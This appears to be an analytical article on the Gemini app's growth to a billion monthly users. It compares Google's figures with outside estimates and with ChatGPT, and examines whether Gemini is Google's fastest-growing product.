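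So people were using Gemini more regularly in 2026 than in 2025, but the ratio of daily to monthly users in July 2025 is missing. If it was still 10 percent, as it had been in March, the app had 45 million daily users then and 135 million a year later. The ratio would have risen to about 14 percent, and the average user would have opened Gemini on a little more than four days a month. A starting ratio of 8 percent would give 11 percent a year later, and 15 percent would give 21 percent. In all three cases, most monthly users would not open the app on a typical day.

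Much of the growth in use seems to have come from people making more requests on the days they used Gemini. Daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If daily users tripled, the average daily user was making more than twice as many requests, though this calculation is rough because the two growth rates cover slightly different years. In March 2025 the average was about four requests a day, based on Google's estimate of 140 million daily queries.

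### Why outside estimates are lower

Outside firms also estimate how many people use Gemini. The most widely reported estimate for 2026 comes from Sensor Tower's State of AI report, published on 16 June. It put Gemini at 662 million monthly users, ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion and Anthropic's Claude at 245 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

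These estimates appear to be for May. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* put Gemini's market share that month at 27.7 percent and ChatGPT's at 46.4 percent. If Gemini's 662 million users are 27.7 percent of the market, the whole market is about 2.4 billion users and ChatGPT's share is about 1.1 billion, which matches Tech Newsday's figure. The user counts and market shares therefore seem to come from the same data.

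The shares are based on "True Audience", which Sensor Tower (2026) described as unique users across an assistant's mobile app and website. Someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop should count only once. But a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini probably counts once for each, so the 2.4 billion is likely well above the number of people who use any AI assistant.

On 19 May 2026 Google said that Gemini had more than 900 million monthly users. Sensor Tower's estimate for that month was at least 238 million lower, a gap of about 26 percent. Both companies may have counted correctly by their own rules, because they collect different information.

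Google can look at records of activity on its own services, while Sensor Tower has to work from a sample. Sensor Tower's *Responsibly Sourced* explains that the firm publishes mobile apps, collects data from users who consent, and treats those users as a statistical panel. One of the apps is StayFree, which shows people how much time they spend on their phones, according to Daring Fireball's *What’s the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023).

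The basic method resembles an opinion poll. Suppose a country has 50 million phone owners and 10,000 of them are on the panel. If 1,500 panelists used Gemini in May, the simplest estimate is 15 percent of the country's phone owners, or 7.5 million people. But people who install an app to cut down on screen time may use AI assistants less than other people do. If the true share is 20 percent, the estimate is 2.5 million too low. A firm can adjust for differences it knows about, such as age, but it is harder to correct for habits it can't see in the rest of the population.

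The panel also covers some countries better than others. The figures for time spent per user in Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) cover 80 markets and exclude China. The firm says its website-tracking service covers more than 56 countries, but Google offers Gemini in far more places than that. Sensor Tower may have ways of filling these gaps, but Google doesn't need to because it sees every request.

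The Android assistant button could explain the whole difference. Google probably counts people who use it, while Sensor Tower defines its audience by the app and the website. If Sensor Tower leaves out people who reach Gemini only through the operating system, it could plausibly miss 238 million people, since it found that this route was about twice as popular as the app among American Android users. Many people who use the button surely use the app or website too, so the estimate would miss only a small share of them.

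Counting accounts rather than people would widen the gap further, since True Audience is supposed to remove duplicates. Not all of Sensor Tower's data do this. *sensortowerR 2.0*, the documentation for a software package that retrieves the firm's data, warns that some audience totals count devices or platform users and "are not deduplicated people". An outside estimate that adds these totals together can therefore also count the same person twice.

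Sensor Tower may also have underestimated ChatGPT. It put the chatbot at about 810 million monthly users in November 2025, up around 6 percent from August. At that pace, ChatGPT would have had about 860 million by February 2026. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI had 900 million *weekly* users that month, and a monthly count can't be lower than a weekly one. The estimate was too low unless it covered only the mobile app or ChatGPT grew faster that winter.

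Sensor Tower's data are more useful for judging whether use is growing. The firm estimated that Gemini's monthly users rose by around 30 percent from August to November 2025, and credited Nano Banana for the increase. Google's figures show a 44 percent rise between late July and late October. The periods differ by about a month, but both sources show a large increase that autumn, and Sensor Tower's estimate doesn't depend on Google's definition of a user.

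### ChatGPT on the same measures

In July 2026 ChatGPT had more users in a week than Gemini had in a month. The Next Web reported that OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told The Verge ChatGPT had reached one billion weekly users that month. Google's monthly figure for Gemini was 950 million. Gemini did not pass one billion until August, so rounding can't change which figure was larger. However, OpenAI and Google may define a user differently.

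Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI had announced one billion users in July across all its products, without saying whether they were weekly or monthly. McCallum clarified which they were, but declined to say how many people used ChatGPT each month.

The Next Web probably compared two different measures when it wrote that Gemini had reached one billion monthly users ten weeks after ChatGPT "on the identical measure". It dated ChatGPT's milestone to 3 June, shortly after the month in which Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile app had passed one billion users. If that estimate was the source, The Next Web compared an outside estimate for one app with Google's own count for an app and a website.

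By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT probably reached one billion monthly users much earlier, though McCallum said only that it had happened "some time ago". ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so it would have had more than a billion monthly users that month if just over a tenth of them skipped a typical week. That seems very likely for a free product that many people use only occasionally.

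| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly users, company figures | 950 million in July 2026; 1 billion in August | Passed 1 billion "some time ago" |
| Weekly users, company figures | None | 900 million in February 2026; 1 billion in July |
| Monthly users in May 2026, estimated by Sensor Tower | 662 million | More than 1.1 billion |
| Minutes per user per month, as reported by Sensor Tower in June 2026 | About 100 | About 215 |
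| Share of US prompts in June 2026, estimated by Comscore | 30 percent | 50 percent |

*State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's summary of its report (Huang, 2026), shows that the average Gemini user spent less than half as many minutes with the assistant as the average ChatGPT user. Time is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a person who gets a good answer quickly spends less time. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to speed alone, and Google's estimates from March 2025 also showed people using Gemini much less than ChatGPT.

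The court slide from that spring also allows a weekly comparison. With 35 million daily users, Gemini could have had at most 245 million different users in a week, and only if nobody used it on more than one day. OpenAI was then reporting more than 400 million weekly users. For July 2026, the illustrative figure of 135 million daily users gives a maximum of 945 million a week. Gemini's real weekly audience was surely well below that, because some people use it every day.

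Gemini has been catching up, however. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 100 million between February and July 2026, or about 20 million (roughly 2 percent) a month. Over nearly the same period, Gemini's monthly users grew by about 36 million (4 percent) a month. The measures differ, but Gemini grew faster in both absolute and percentage terms.

The Next Web based this comparison on the 50 million users Gemini gained just before its milestone, but that period is too short to measure growth reliably. Over five months, Gemini's lead in growth is smaller but better supported.

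ChatGPT also still had new users to gain when its growth slowed. When Sensor Tower reported growth of only 6 percent in late 2025, it suggested that ChatGPT might be nearing saturation, the point at which most people who want a product already have it. Six months later, the firm estimated that the mobile app alone had one billion users, at least 23 percent more than its November estimate of 810 million.

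Comscore, which measures audiences, estimated that Gemini's share of US prompts across seven AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Rijo, who reported these figures, noted that Comscore had not disclosed its panel sizes or margins of error. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* put Gemini at a quarter of US daily users in early 2026. The two estimates measure different things, but both give Gemini a substantial share of regular American use.

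EMARKETER also reported churn, the share of users who stop using a product over a given period. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 25 percent, followed by Claude and xAI's Grok at 36 percent each. If the comparison included Gemini, its rate was higher than 36 percent. High churn would be plausible for an app that many people discover through a phone button or a popular image trend. It would also mean Gemini had to attract many new users just to keep its total from falling.

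A weekly figure for Gemini would make the comparison with ChatGPT much clearer. Google did not publish one with its August announcement, and The Next Web suggested that continued silence would itself indicate how the two compare. Silence is weak evidence, because Google had reported monthly users for more than a year before OpenAI announced its billion weekly users. Still, Google would have an obvious reason to publish a weekly figure if it were close to a billion.

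### How many users pay

Google has not said how many people pay for Gemini. In August 2026, its consumer plans ranged from $7.99 a month for Google AI Plus to $100 for Google AI Ultra, according to SiliconANGLE. Rijo found that Alphabet's third-quarter results in October did not include the number of paying AI subscribers, revenue for the app or a daily user figure.

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February 2026, Pichai said the company had more than 325 million paid subscriptions across its consumer services, and singled out Google One and YouTube Premium. That total includes subscriptions bought only to watch YouTube without advertisements, so it can't show what share of Gemini's 750 million users at the time were paying.

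On the same call, Pichai said Google had sold more than 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses. A seat is a license that an employer buys for one employee. Even if all those employees also used the Gemini app, they would have made up only about 1 percent of its monthly users.

From 9 October 2026, Google limited free accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they could previously use, according to Rijo. People who wanted Flash or Pro needed a paid plan. This may have increased the number of subscribers or led some free users to open the app less often, but the October results don't reflect the change because they cover only the period up to the end of September.

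Subscription revenue depends as much on the mix of plans as on the number of subscribers. If 1 percent of a billion users paid US prices, those 10 million subscribers would bring in about $960 million a year if all chose the cheapest plan and $12 billion if all chose the most expensive. Students with a free year of a paid plan would bring in nothing, although Google could still count them as subscribers.

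## Is Gemini Google's fastest-growing product ever?

When the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users, Pichai called it "our fastest growing product ever" in the post that iPhone in Canada reproduced. Google's blog called it "the fastest-growing product in Google's history". Neither gave a measure of growth or named the previous record holder.

The claim could mean that Gemini took the least time to reach a billion users after launch, that it added the most users per month, or that it had the highest percentage growth. Different products could lead on each measure, because a small product can grow by a high percentage while adding few users.

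Google probably based its claim on how quickly Gemini reached one billion monthly users, since its blog post presented the record as a result of passing that mark. Gemini very likely took less time to get there than the thirteen products that Google says reached a billion before it. It was not faster than AI Mode, which Google leaves off its list of products.

### When to start the clock

Gemini took 41, 30 or 21 months to reach a billion users, depending on which launch counts as the first.

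| Starting point | Date | Months to one billion | Monthly users at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard's public release | 21 March 2023 | 41 | None |
| New name and Android app | 8 February 2024 | 30 | About 52 million website visitors, by Similarweb's estimate |
| iPhone app | 14 November 2024 | 21 | About 90 million, by Google's count for October |

Bard's release is the fairest start. Google's billion almost certainly includes people who use Gemini on the web, and that website opened as Bard.

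Gemini's time to a billion users should include the period when Bard was an experiment with a waitlist in two countries. Gmail was open only by invitation for almost three years, and Stuff (2019) counted those years when it wrote that Gmail took nearly 12 years to reach a billion users.

Google released Gemini's Android app the same day it changed the service's name in February 2024, which strengthens the case for counting growth from that date. Android later supplied most of Gemini's mobile users. The date makes sense for anyone who thinks of Gemini mainly as a phone app, but the service already had tens of millions of users by then.

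Gizmodo counted from the iPhone app's release, which is a poor starting point because the app came nine months after the Android version and served a small minority of users.

### The thirteen older products

Pichai said in May 2026 that Google had 13 products with more than a billion users each. The table below uses the list of them in Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) includes Discover, Google's news feed, instead of Authenticator, an app that generates login codes.

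The dates when Google's products reached a billion users are only partly documented. Search, YouTube, Maps, Android and Chrome had reached a billion by Google's I/O conference in May 2015, while Gmail had 900 million users, according to SlashGear's *Google Celebrates Its Billion-User Products* (2015). TechSpot's *Google Photos passes the one billion user mark* listed nine products with a billion users in July 2019. Calendar, Authenticator, Lens and Messages were not among them, so they must have reached a billion later.

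| Product | Launch | Reached a billion users | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 1998 | By May 2015 | No reliable date |
| Gmail | April 2004 | 2016 | Nearly 12 years |
| Maps | February 2005 | By May 2015 | No reliable date |
| YouTube | 2005 | By May 2015 | No reliable date |
| Calendar | April 2006 | Between July 2019 and May 2026 | More than 13 years |
| Chrome | September 2008 | By May 2015 | At most 6 years 8 months |
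| Android | October 2008 | By June 2014 | At most 5 years 8 months |
| Authenticator | 2010 | Between July 2019 and May 2026 | More than 8 years |
| Play | March 2012; October 2008 as Android Market | By May 2015 | At most 3 years 3 months; 6 years 7 months from 2008 |
| Drive | April 2012 | 2018 | About 6 years |
| Messages | November 2014 | Between July 2019 and May 2026 | More than 4 years 8 months |
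| Photos | May 2015 | Summer 2019 | About 4 years |
| Lens | October 2017 | Between July 2019 and May 2026 | More than 1 year 9 months |

Most of these products took much longer than Gemini's 41 months to reach a billion users. To match that, Search would have needed a billion users by early 2002, before a billion people were online. The mobile apps for Maps, Chrome and YouTube took between five and eight years, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users Faster Than Any App in History*.

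Some of these counts were not of monthly users. Android's billion in June 2014 was the number of devices active over 30 days, and VentureBeat pointed out that some people own several, so Android reached a billion monthly users later than the table suggests. Reports of Chrome's 2015 figure didn't give the period it covered, though Chrome had a billion monthly users on mobile devices alone by May 2016, according to Android Authority's *Google's progress by the numbers* (2016).

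Google Photos is one of the two close cases. It passed a billion users "barely four years" after its launch, according to 9to5Google's *Google Photos has over 1 billion users* (2019). That is about 49 months, eight more than Gemini took, counting from Bard's release. Photos didn't start from nothing either, since it grew out of the photo features in Google+, the company's failed social network, and came preinstalled on Android phones.

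Android Police (2019) described Google Photos' billion as "active users" but didn't say over what period. The measure affects the date, since the app had already passed a billion downloads in 2017. If Google counted Photos users over longer than a month, Photos would have reached a billion monthly users later, and Gemini's lead would be larger.

The Photos count may have been broad. Google Maps took about five years to reach a billion monthly users, the fastest of any mobile app until ChatGPT, according to Sensor Tower figures in *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users* (Shah, 2026). A Photos app with a billion monthly users after four years would have beaten Maps. Google may have included people who used Photos only on the web, or Sensor Tower may have had a lower estimate for the app.

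### Google Play and the problem of new names

Google Play, the Android app store, is the other close case. Like Gemini, it launched under a different name. It opened as Android Market in October 2008 and became Google Play in March 2012.

Google announced on 28 May 2015 that Google Play was reaching more than a billion users "every month" (Powers, 2015, *Empowering successful global businesses on Google Play*). Press reports dated the milestone to September 2015, when Android Police (2015) wrote that more than a billion people had used the store in a recent 30-day period. Both counts were monthly, so they are directly comparable with Gemini's.

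Using the earlier date, Play took at most 39 months from its renaming to reach a billion users, which is less than Gemini's 41 months from Bard's release. Using the September date, Play would have taken almost 43 months, and Gemini would appear faster.

That comparison puts Gemini at a disadvantage, though, because it counts Gemini's time under its old name but not Play's. Gemini was faster when both are measured from the same starting point. From first release, Gemini took 41 months and Play took up to 79. From renaming, Gemini took 30 months and Play took up to 39.

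Play's figures are upper limits, since it may have passed a billion users before Google said so. To match Gemini's 30 months, it would have needed a billion users by September 2014, when Android was on only slightly more than a billion active devices. Some people had more than one of those devices, and Android's total also included devices running versions without the Play store, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Fifth of World Population Now Use an Android Device* (2015). Play therefore almost certainly had fewer than a billion users then.

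Lens, which identifies things in pictures, is harder to rule out. It would have matched Gemini's 41 months if it had reached a billion users by about March 2021, which the dates in the table allow. Discover is also hard to rule out if it belongs on the list, because Google gave the feed that name only in 2018. Google has the exact dates for both and would have had to overlook one of its own products to get the claim wrong, so the risk of an error is probably small.

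### Users per month and percentage growth

Gemini also does well on users added per month. It gained an average of about 43 million a month between October 2024 and August 2026, or 25 million a month measured from Bard's release. Photos gained an average of about 20 million a month on the way to its first billion.

Android grew by 400 million devices in the fifteen months to September 2015, according to Neowin, or about 27 million a month. Android Police wrote that this increase had happened since "Google I/O back in June", apparently confusing June 2014 with June 2015. If Android had added 400 million devices in three months, it would have grown by more than 130 million a month, far faster than Gemini ever did.

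Timing each product from its first 100 million users avoids the argument over launch dates. Google Photos had more than 100 million users within six months of its debut and 500 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *Over One Billion are now using Google photos* (2019). It took more than three and a half years to grow from 100 million to a billion, while Gemini took at most 21 months.

Gemini grew much more slowly at first. Nineteen months after Bard's release, it had only 90 million monthly users, a number Google Photos had passed less than six months after its own release. "Fastest-growing" therefore describes Gemini's last two years better than its whole history.

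Percentage growth is the least useful measure of which product grew fastest, because it favors products that start with few users. An obscure app that went from a hundred users to ten thousand in its first week would outrank every Google product. Percentage growth is a meaningful comparison only between products of similar size or over the same period.

Estimates of Gemini's growth vary widely by source, even over nearly the same period. By Google's figures, Gemini's monthly users grew by more than 600 percent between October 2024 and October 2025. Tech Digest reported Sensor Tower estimates that put Gemini's growth at 170 percent in the year to November 2025, slightly below ChatGPT's 180 percent. The one-month difference can't explain a gap this large. Sensor Tower probably undercounts Gemini's users on Android, which may be part of the reason, or its estimate for 2024 may have been higher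 than Google's.

### A larger online population

Gemini had far more potential users than Google's older products did. Android was on 1.4 billion active devices in September 2015 and had more than three billion users by May 2026. One billion is about 71 percent of the 2015 device count but less than a third of the 2026 user count.

Reaching a billion users in 2015 was in one sense a bigger achievement for Google Play than it was for Gemini, because Play's billion included most Android users at the time. A product with the same share of Android users in 2026 would have more than two billion. But Play had the advantage of being where most Android owners got their apps.

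The same adjustment makes Photos' early growth look even better. Its first 100 million users equaled about 7 percent of Android's total at the time, and 7 percent of three billion is 210 million. Gemini passed that number between October 2024 and March 2025, at least 19 months after Bard's release.

Google could also put Gemini on phones that people already owned, whereas the growth of older products depended on people buying phones. In 2015 Pichai attributed much of Android's growth to countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, where the number of Android users had doubled in a year and many people were getting their first smartphone.

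Gemini's faster growth isn't good evidence that it was more appealing than Gmail, because Google launched Gmail when few people had a phone that could run it. But the size of the online population can't explain differences in growth between Gemini and products from the same years, and the fastest-growing of those also came from Google.

### AI Mode and AI Overviews

Google announced AI Mode's rollout on 20 May 2025, when Fortune (2025) described it as a "ChatGPT-like experience in Search". On 19 May 2026, Pichai said that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly active users "in just a year". Cai (2026) reported the figure as about one billion.

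Twelve months is less than a third of the time Gemini took from Bard's release. Even counting from its iPhone launch, the most favorable start date, Gemini took 21 months.

AI Mode also grew faster on the other measures. It added an average of about 83 million monthly users each month in its first year, roughly twice Gemini's average since October 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), its queries more than doubled every quarter, which amounts to at least 16-fold growth over four quarters. Gemini's daily requests grew about sevenfold over the same year. However, query growth doesn't measure user growth, and high percentage growth is easier for a new product.

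Google has also dated AI Mode's growth from a later start, with Pichai saying in July 2026 that it had passed a billion users "since expanding AI Mode globally last October". Counting from that expansion would cut the time to reach a billion users to about seven months. This has the same flaw as counting Gemini from its iPhone app, because people were already using AI Mode before October.

AI Overviews probably grew faster than the Gemini app. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024, expanded them to other countries in August and began a rollout to more than 100 countries on 28 October, according to PPC Land's timeline. In *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, Google said that with the October expansion they would have more than 1 billion users worldwide every month.

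That was a forecast, but PPC Land listed a billion monthly users as a fact, while Engadget's *Google is expanding AI Overviews in Search to more than 100 countries* called it a plan. AI Overviews reached a billion about six months after launch if Google's forecast was right, and took no more than 14 months even if it was too optimistic, because Deccan Chronicle reported two billion users in July 2025.

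Google's claim about Gemini is therefore true only if AI Mode and AI Overviews are features of Search rather than products. AI Overviews are naturally seen as a feature. People see them without choosing to, so a count of their users mostly shows how widely Google displays them. Some people would rather not see them. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that its writer had installed a browser extension to hide the summaries.

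AI Mode is a harder case. Pichai called it an "upgrade to Search", and in July he said Google had combined it with AI Overviews in a single search experience. In May, Google counted thirteen products with at least a billion users each. Neither published list of those products included AI Mode or AI Overviews, although both had enough users to qualify. Google left them out almost three months before the Gemini announcement, so it did not change its definition to give Gemini the record.

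But AI Mode has its own name, launch date and user count, and it does much the same job as the Gemini app. Pichai also announced AI Mode's billion users in the part of the speech headed "Momentum with our products".

Google is also inconsistent about which features count as products. Both lists of the thirteen include Lens, which many people open through a camera button in Search or another Google app. Neowin's list also includes Discover, which for most people appears as a feed in the Google app or beside their phone's home screen. If those count as products, AI Mode probably should too.

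The best argument for leaving AI Mode out is that it inherited its audience from Search, which had more than three billion users. Google only had to get a third of them to try a new way of searching. Gemini also inherited users, from Google Assistant and from phones that came with the app, though its advantage was smaller.

Pichai's claim is defensible under Google's own definition of a product, which predates the claim. But someone who heard "our fastest growing product ever" would probably not guess that another Google chatbot had reached a billion monthly users three months earlier, after only a year.

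### Did Gemini beat ChatGPT's record?

Google claimed a record only among its own products. Gizmodo claimed that Gemini also beat ChatGPT, counting Gemini from November 2024 and ChatGPT from 2022. By that count, Gemini took 21 months and ChatGPT took more than three years.

The comparison uses an iPhone app launch for one product and a website launch for the other. It also sets Sensor Tower's May 2026 estimate for ChatGPT's mobile app against Google's own, broader count for Gemini.

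Matching the start dates and measures gives quite different results:

| What is compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First public release to a billion, with the mismatched counts | About 42 months | 41 months |
| First public release to a billion, app and website together | Probably 39 months or less | 41 months |
| First mobile app to a billion app users, by Sensor Tower's estimates | 36 months | Not reached by May 2026 |

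The first row shows why the race can look so close. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about 16 weeks before Google opened Bard to the public. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) dates ChatGPT's billion to 3 June 2026, about ten weeks before Gemini's. Counting from Bard's launch, Gemini would have been about six weeks faster.

But that date appears to come from Sensor Tower's app-only estimate, which Reuters had reported the day before. ChatGPT must have reached a billion earlier if people who used it only on the web are also counted.

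OpenAI's weekly figures suggest that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users by February 2026. That is no more than 39 months after its launch, about two months faster than Gemini.

Sensor Tower's own data give a similar date. Tech Newsday reported the firm's estimate that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users across its app and website by the end of May. *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the app was growing by 62 percent a year, or about 4 percent a month. If the combined audience grew at the same rate, it passed a billion in about March, roughly 40 months after ChatGPT's launch.

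ChatGPT probably reached a billion monthly users faster, but a difference of one or two months is small given how rough these dates are. OpenAI has never said exactly when ChatGPT passed that mark.

ChatGPT's lead is much clearer among mobile apps. OpenAI released the first ChatGPT app, for iPhones in the United States, in May 2023, and Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) says it took "just three years" to reach a billion monthly users. Shah put it at roughly three and a half years, counting from the website's launch in November 2022. Three years is the right figure because the estimate covers only the app.

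Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million users in May 2026, including those on the website, so the app alone can't have had more. The app had therefore not reached a billion users by Sensor Tower's count 27 months after its Android launch. That count is the only measure by which anyone has declared ChatGPT the record holder. But Sensor Tower probably undercounts Gemini on Android, so its estimate doesn't show how long the app would take to reach a billion by Google's count.

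Older growth records also depend on the start date used. Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but eight by Stuff's dates, 2004 and 2012. The six-year figure probably starts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public after two years of serving mainly students. ChatGPT and Gemini were both much faster by either count.

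Gizmodo also wrote that Gemini's growth seemed to be accelerating while ChatGPT's was slowing. But Gemini's share of web visits to AI chatbots and similar sites fell from about 27.8 percent around May to 25.6 percent in August and 24.2 percent in October, according to Similarweb figures reported by 林. ChatGPT's share had risen slightly since April, and Claude's had climbed from 2.3 to 11.5 percent in a year. These figures leave out mobile apps, where Gemini may have been doing better, and a smaller share of a growing market can still mean more visits.
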